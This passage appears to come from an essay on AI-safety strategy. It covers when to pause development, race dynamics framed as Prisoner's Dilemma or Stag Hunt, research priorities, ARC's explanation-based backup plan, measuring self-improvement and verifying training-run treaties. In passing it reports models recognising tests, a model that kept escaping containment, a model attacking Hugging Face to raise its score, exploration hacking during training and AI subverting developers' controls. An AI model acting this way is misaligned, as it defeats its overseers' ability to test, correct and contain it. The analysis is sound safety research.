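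He also lets developers test the system during the pause and use the results to decide when to launch. In this version, a system with a 20 per cent chance of causing catastrophe still passes each test 80 per cent of the time. The tests usually identify a terrible system but cannot reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. Real tests might do worse, because models have already learned to recognise when they are being tested.

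In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström classes Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI, a position Häggström finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom claims less for the paper. In an opening note to the forum version, he wrote that he had left out other important factors, including an analysis aimed at minimising existential risk. In the comments on *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, someone who appears to be Bostrom replied that he would not argue that considering only existing people is the correct approach.

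### When others keep going

A delay saves nobody if a less careful developer builds superintelligence in the meantime. The leading developer could use its lead to take extra precautions, which Bostrom considers relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But the leaders are only a few months apart, so this could delay the transition by a few months at most. A government could impose a longer pause on its own companies, but that could move the work abroad or, if the pause exempted national security, into the military.

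Even a pause that everyone observed could make later progress more abrupt. Factories would keep producing chips, and researchers might keep improving algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the two together increase effective compute about tenfold a year. If that growth continued through a two-year pause, the first training run afterwards could use up to 100 times as much effective compute as the last one before it. Without the pause, developers might have reached the same point through several models and learned something from each.

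A pause could avoid this outcome. The ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want covers chips and algorithms, partly to stop such a build-up. A speed limit after a pause could also make developers use the extra computing power in stages, though this would lengthen the delay. The objection applies most strongly to short pauses that stop only the largest training runs.

### Is it a Prisoner's Dilemma?

People often describe the race as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither did. Conitzer tests this with a simple game. Two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting gives a player a benefit of 1. Each process that anyone starts does expected damage *r* to both players. If the risks add up, the payoffs are:

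| | The other starts | The other does not start |
|---|---|---|
| You start | 1 − 2*r* | 1 − *r* |
| You do not start | −*r* | 0 |

Starting changes a player's payoff by 1 − *r* whatever the other player does, so each player should start if *r* is below 1. If both start, each gets 1 − 2*r*, which is a loss when *r* is above 1/2. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma only when *r* is between 1/2 and 1. At *r* = 3/4, for example, each player loses 1/2 when both start, but neither wants to be the only one to hold back. At *r* = 1/4, both gain by starting. At *r* = 3/2, starting lowers a player's own payoff, so neither should start.

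Conitzer then supposes that a second attempt adds no risk, which would be true if recursive self-improvement either always ended in disaster or never did, but nobody knew which. If both players start, each gets 1 − *r* instead of 1 − 2*r*, and the other payoffs stay the same. This game is never a Prisoner's Dilemma. When *r* is below 1, both players gain by starting. When *r* is above 1, each wants to do whatever the other does, which makes the game a Stag Hunt.

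Conitzer explains the Stag Hunt with two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles. If one neighbour lights them, the other may as well light them too, since the house will burn down anyway if it is flammable. Neither would light a candle if the other didn't. He thinks they might have got into this absurd situation gradually, by lighting tiny candles for years until only big ones were available. AI companies may similarly expect one another to go ahead because they always have.

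He suspects that the real situation is somewhere between the two games, which call for different kinds of agreement to delay. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each side gains by cheating, so an agreement needs penalties as well as inspections. In a Stag Hunt, a player who is confident that the other has stopped has no reason to go ahead, so good verification might be enough. Amodei's argument that others will go ahead regardless fits the Stag Hunt better, and it would no longer apply if he could see that they had stopped.

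The players may also disagree about *r*. Suppose one company thinks it is 1/4 and the other 3/2. The first will start whatever the second does. If the risks are not additive, the second will then start too, although it believes the result will be terrible for both. Inspections alone would not prevent this. The second company would have to convince the first that the danger is real, or get a government to stop it.

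### What the time would be for

In Bostrom's formula, waiting helps only to the extent that safety work reduces the risk in the meantime. A delay therefore has to stop capabilities from advancing while letting safety research continue. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 covered tool-using evaluations of its most capable models as well as training. That was a sensible way to contain a model that kept escaping, but researchers learn little about a model without running it. During a longer pause, they would need secure access to existing models and enough chips to run experiments.

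Extra time would help most with work that AI labour cannot speed up, such as outside review, negotiation between governments, and long tests of whether a model's aims drift.

The purpose of a delay also affects when it should come. Bostrom makes a good case that researchers learn most from a system close to the one they are worried about, and he warns that a pause that seems pointless could discredit later ones. But a government cannot impose a late pause unless it already has inspectors in the companies, ways to verify what its rivals are doing, and the legal power to stop a training run. Anyone who prefers a late pause therefore has reason to start preparing early. If the preparations are not ready in time, a government may have to choose between pausing too soon and not pausing at all.

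The people who impose a delay also have to decide beforehand what would end it, though any standard for resuming has problems. Bostrom compares those who pause without setting an end to someone who has decided to swim but balks at the cold water, and who says "not today" on every new date he sets. Competition could instead end a pause when a rival catches up, whatever researchers have learned by then. Researchers could guard against both dangers by naming the faults they expect to fix and having outsiders check after a year. If the risk had not fallen by then, another year of the same work would be hard to justify, and they would need a different research plan or a much longer halt.

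## Which research should come first?

With or without a delay, what to study first depends on what someone thinks is missing. A person who thinks nobody can explain models' goals would hire mathematicians, and a person who thinks companies ignore good evidence would hire inspectors. Few people have named a result that would change their minds, so the last column of this table is inferred from their arguments.

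| Position | What is missing | What to study now | What can wait | What result should change the holder's mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory first | A reason to expect that good behaviour will last | Why trained models behave as they do in new situations | More tests of present models | Methods fixed in advance keep working on much stronger models |
| Iteration | Experience with failures close to the dangerous ones | Small failures produced on purpose, and which repairs last | A general theory of intelligence | Repaired faults return in forms that monitors miss |
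| Automated research | Skilled labour, and ways to check AI's work | How to judge research that has no score | Problems that AI will soon solve faster | Reviewers keep approving work with planted errors |
| Long delay | Time, and the means to enforce a halt | Inspection methods, and conditions for resuming | Research that needs stronger models | Trial inspections miss hidden training runs |
| No rapid transition | Knowledge of how AI affects institutions | Reliability in ordinary use, and the strength of the improvement loop | Control of superintelligence | AI research keeps accelerating without matching growth in people or chips |

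Those who want theory first want a reason to expect AI to behave well in situations that nobody has tested. Researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and the startup Timaeus founded the nonprofit Sequent (now called Resolution) in 2026 to find one. It seeks "principled reasons" for confidence that alignment in training and tests carries over to long tasks in the world (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*). If methods fixed in advance kept working on several generations of stronger models, theory would look less urgent. But an AI planning a treacherous turn would produce the same record until it turned, so this result should reduce the worry without removing it.

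Advocates of iteration would keep producing small failures and fixing them. They should worry if a fault they have fixed returns where their monitors cannot detect it, because they would stop learning from failures. Christiano, who made the best-known case for iteration, now doubts that researchers will learn much from future failures. He thinks nothing conceptually new has to happen between a model that attacks Hugging Face to get a better score and one that tries to take over the US government. If he is right, researchers already have the failure they need to study.

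People who would rely on automated research expect AI to make research labour plentiful. Anthropic says that researchers' time limits progress on measurable faults, and AI can already do much of that work. Human researchers should therefore spend their time on how to check research whose results can't be scored. If reviewers with the best available tools kept approving safety arguments that contained deliberately planted errors, more AI labour would mostly produce more research that nobody could trust.

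For a long delay, research on enforcement should come first. Genewein and colleagues list the practical form of a slowdown as an open question, including whether governments should tax AI development or prohibit it. Once a halt was in place, alignment researchers could take the time they needed. But if trial inspections repeatedly missed hidden training runs, the halt would mainly restrain the people who chose to obey it.

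People who expect no rapid transition would rather study how reliable AI is in hospitals and offices. They still have a reason to want the improvement loop measured, because their view depends on the loop staying weak. Several years of unexplained acceleration would be strong evidence against that view. But if they are wrong, there may not be several years, so they should say beforehand how much acceleration over a few months would be enough to change their minds.

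### When early work is worth more

Toby Ord considered the order of work in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. His main reason to wait is nearsightedness, his term for how people see a danger less clearly the further away it is. They may therefore work on the wrong problem, or on one that others would have solved anyway. He thought that specific research on a distant risk might easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

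Some work is more valuable when done early. Changing direction helps most before a field has gone far the wrong way. Training and better organisation bring benefits for longer if they come sooner. Recruiting can multiply the number of people available later. Some research also has what Ord calls serial depth, meaning that each stage must be complete before the next can begin, as with the floors of a skyscraper.

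In 2014 the experts in a survey he cited gave a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI. Given that much time, he recommended spending the next decade mostly on setting direction, building skills and recruiting people, and leaving most specific research until later. He allowed for some early research, such as work to find out whether a risk was credible.

The same reasoning leads to different advice when time is short. A field that grows by 20 per cent a year because its members recruit and train others would be about 237 times as large after 30 years, but only 73 per cent larger after three. Nearsightedness also matters less if today's models closely resemble the dangerous ones. Someone who expects a transition by 2029 should therefore do direct research now, while someone who expects it in 2060 can still follow the original recommendation.

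### Work that cannot be hurried

A simple formula shows why serial depth matters. If a programme includes *s* years of steps that must follow one another and *p* person-years of work that people can share, then *n* people finish it in

*T* = *s* + *p*/*n* years.

A theory programme with *s* = 8 and *p* = 20 would take ten people 10 years and a hundred people 8.2 years. An evaluation programme with *s* = 0.5 and *p* = 15 would take ten people two years and a hundred people about eight months. A government that suddenly became alarmed could finish the evaluations quickly by hiring more people, but the theory would still take at least eight years if nobody had started it.

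Ord was least certain about this effect. The business examples he knew of suggested that serial work needs a head start of a couple of years at most. Fundamental science can take much longer, but nobody knows how many steps a theory of alignment would require.

Researchers can sometimes turn serial work into parallel work. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes how the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute splits a broad safety claim into smaller problems that different people can work on at once. One of these is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain behaviour during training so that the training cannot reinforce it. The team can evaluate solutions with proofs as well as experiments. However, the solutions support the broad claim only if it was split correctly, and finding the right split may be one of the slow steps.

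Another method is to pursue several theories at once, as Sequent planned to do with learning theory, game theory and other approaches. One may turn out to need fewer steps than the others, though working on them in parallel does not make any one of them faster. If ten approaches each had an independent one-in-ten chance of succeeding in time, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 65 per cent. The chance would be lower if they shared a mistaken assumption.

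AI could shorten even the serial steps if it reasons faster than people do, which raises the question of whether to leave the theory to AI.

### What can be left to later AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue against preparing only for alignment and leaving every other problem to an aligned superintelligence. They accept that some work can wait. If AI will soon transform drug discovery, for example, a manual search for drug candidates today will matter only until it does. They give several reasons why other work cannot wait:

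1. Some problems arrive before AI can solve them. A group might use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and would then control any superintelligence that could have helped remove it.
2. Some agreements are possible only while the outcome is uncertain. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of future power to a 20 per cent chance of all of it, but a country that had already won would have no reason to share.
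3. Some processes remain slow however good the AI is, such as negotiating treaties and replacing leaders.
4. Early work can bring AI's help forward, for example by collecting the data that a useful system would need.

These reasons apply to alignment research too, but MacAskill and Moorhouse are discussing what to leave to an AI that is already aligned, and some alignment research has to be done before such an AI exists.

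Mathematics seems a better candidate to postpone. Genewein and colleagues mention an OpenAI run that produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many of them in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. But a computer cannot check whether a theorem about "honesty" describes the honesty people need from a model. It might therefore be sensible for people to work on definitions now and leave many of the proofs to AI.

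Christiano does not want to leave even this much for later. He thinks AI may still be poor at conceptual research when people most need it, and he expects people to be too busy with immediate threats to develop a new approach. AI researchers would also have trouble fitting serial work, where each step depends on the last, into a few months. He thinks that if existing methods fail, people will be glad of any thinking they did in advance.

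### Protective knowledge before dangerous capability

In 2002, Bostrom proposed another principle, differential technological development, which means speeding up technologies that protect people relative to those that endanger them. Even if people will eventually invent both a virus and its vaccine, they are much better off if the vaccine comes first. MacAskill and Moorhouse apply similar reasoning to AI. They think people can partly choose the order in which AI products appear, and want developers to start early on tools for forecasting, checking arguments and advising governments.

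It is hard to decide which research should come first when the same work helps with safety and speeds up AI development. According to the introduction to Christiano's November lectures, the kind of training that taught a simulated robot to do a backflip became a key technique behind ChatGPT. It made language models easier to direct and also turned them into products worth racing to build.

One can judge research that advances both safety and capabilities by comparing how much time it saves each field. A tool that saves safety researchers six months and capabilities researchers one month gives safety an extra five months. A coding assistant that saves both groups a year gives safety no advantage and leaves governments with one less year to prepare.

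### Ten years of theory or two years of evaluation

Suppose a funder has one team of ten people and must choose which of the two programmes above to do first. The funder thinks there is a 70 per cent chance of having at least two years before the first critical try, a 30 per cent chance of at least ten, and a 25 per cent chance of at least twelve. Let *e* and *t* be the average reductions in risk from the evaluations and the theory, respectively, if each is finished in time. Both averages account for the chance that the research fails.

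- Evaluations first: they finish in year 2 and the theory in year 12, for an expected benefit of 0.70*e* + 0.25*t*.
- Theory first: it finishes in year 10 and the evaluations in year 12, for an expected benefit of 0.30*t* + 0.25*e*.

The evaluations should come first if 0.45*e* is more than 0.05*t*, that is, if the theory is worth less than nine times as much as the evaluations. Starting the theory two years late matters only if time runs out between the tenth and twelfth years, and this funder puts the chance of that at 5 per cent.

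Someone who expects a treaty to hold for about a decade would get a different answer. If the three probabilities were 95, 80 and 50 per cent, the theory should come first whenever it is worth more than 1.5 times as much as the evaluations.

The funder could also put five people on each programme. The evaluations would then take three and a half years. If all ten people then worked on the theory and made steady progress, they would complete it about 10.6 years from the start. Compared with doing the evaluations first, splitting the team delays the evaluations by 18 months and brings the theory forward by about 17. If the two programmes are equally valuable, splitting the team is better only when time is more likely to run out around the eleventh year than around the third. Mathematicians and test engineers are not interchangeable, which is another reason to start both programmes at once.

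The value of the evaluations is easy to overestimate. Models may learn to recognise the tests, or developers may change how they build models, and results from year 2 might then be of little use for judging the system that matters in year 8. But good evaluations could also help the funder see which theory is worth developing and how much time is left. These two possibilities could affect which research should come first more than a better estimate of the date would.

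### The Alignment Research Center's backup plan

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit led by Christiano, is doing theoretical research on how to produce formal explanations of what neural networks do. This is the backup he now works on.

An explanation of how a neural network works might let researchers estimate how often it will misbehave without testing it, even in situations they cannot safely create. Anyone who knows how dice work can calculate, without rolling them, that the chance of ten dice all landing on six is (1/6)^10, or about one in 60 million. For a neural network, researchers can usually only run tests. To be 95 per cent confident that a model misbehaves in fewer than one in a billion cases, they would need about three billion tests without a failure, drawn from the situations in which the model will be used.

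ARC's plan has three steps:

1. Find an explanation of why a network behaves as it does on its training data.
2. Use the explanation to predict its behaviour in other situations, for example whether it tells the truth only when it believes someone is training it.
3. Change the training so that it penalises bad behaviour the explanation predicts, before the behaviour occurs.

The plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that every regularity in a computation has an explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour by training, which he thinks is less likely than not. The second assumption would have to hold for models with trillions of parameters, far larger than anything mathematicians have explained.

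He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Allowing for smaller benefits too, he thinks its work over the next few years might reduce the risk of takeover from 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months, so trying it risks less time than a ten-year programme would.

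The backup's value depends on how likely the main methods are to fail. Christiano estimates a 20 to 30 per cent chance that they break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Critics consider this too low, since developers cannot reliably align even their present models. If they are right, ARC's work is more valuable than he claims. Even if his estimate is correct, a takeover might still happen because companies applied workable methods carelessly, which a theory would do little to prevent.

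### Measuring the improvement loop

Genewein and colleagues propose "recursive improvement scaling laws", which would use early data to predict how far self-improvement will go and when it will level off. They distinguish three ways AI can improve AI: writing better code and designs, producing data and tools that later systems reuse, and dividing work among specialised systems. They want researchers to measure each separately, because one may stall while another continues.

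Predicting where the process levels off will be hard. Suppose two processes start at a capability of 1 and grow at the same initial rate along standard S-shaped curves, but one has a ceiling of 100 and the other 1,000. When a process with no ceiling would have reached 10, the first is at 9.2 and the second at 9.9. Researchers would need measurements accurate to a few per cent to tell them apart, and METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration were much less precise. Researchers may therefore be able to tell from early data that the loop has started long before they can predict where it will level off.

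More direct measures might help. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking how researchers spend their time, how research spending divides between capital and labour, and how often AI systems subvert their developers' controls. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) discusses a proposal for companies to record how long they take to discover defects and how much human review the faulty work had received. Such records arrive late, because a company can count a defect only after finding it.

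Nobody has agreed what to do when these numbers rise. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Anthropic has published several such measures without proposing levels that would trigger limits. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing beforehand on a point that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. A clear trigger would stop people from getting used to each small advance, though companies would have to report the figure honestly.

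Publishing research on the self-improvement loop can also be dangerous. If a formula showed regulators which inputs drive self-improvement, companies could use it to decide what to buy more of. Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting METR's assessment. Outside auditors could see the details and publish only whether a company had crossed an agreed limit.

### Tools for checking agreements

In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed a way for countries to check one another's training runs without constant access to the computers. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, developers would keep records of each run, and inspectors would check whether the snapshots matched the records. If a secret run left snapshots on 1 per cent of a country's chips, inspecting 300 chips at random would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of those chips.

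This works only if inspectors know where the chips are and nobody can tamper with the snapshots. A country might keep an unregistered data centre, or make its secret training run efficient enough to need very few chips. Engineers could test these weaknesses now by having one team hide a training run and another look for it. Inspectors would also need a way to check records without learning commercial or military secrets, or governments would refuse to let them in.

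Verification is a good candidate for early research under almost any position in the table. It does little to make AI more capable, and a country that never signs a treaty loses only the cost of the research. Much of the work is also slow, because manufacturers have to design security features into chips before making them, and older chips stay in use for years. AI could help design these features and search records for cheating, but rival governments would still have to satisfy themselves that the AI was not working for the other side.
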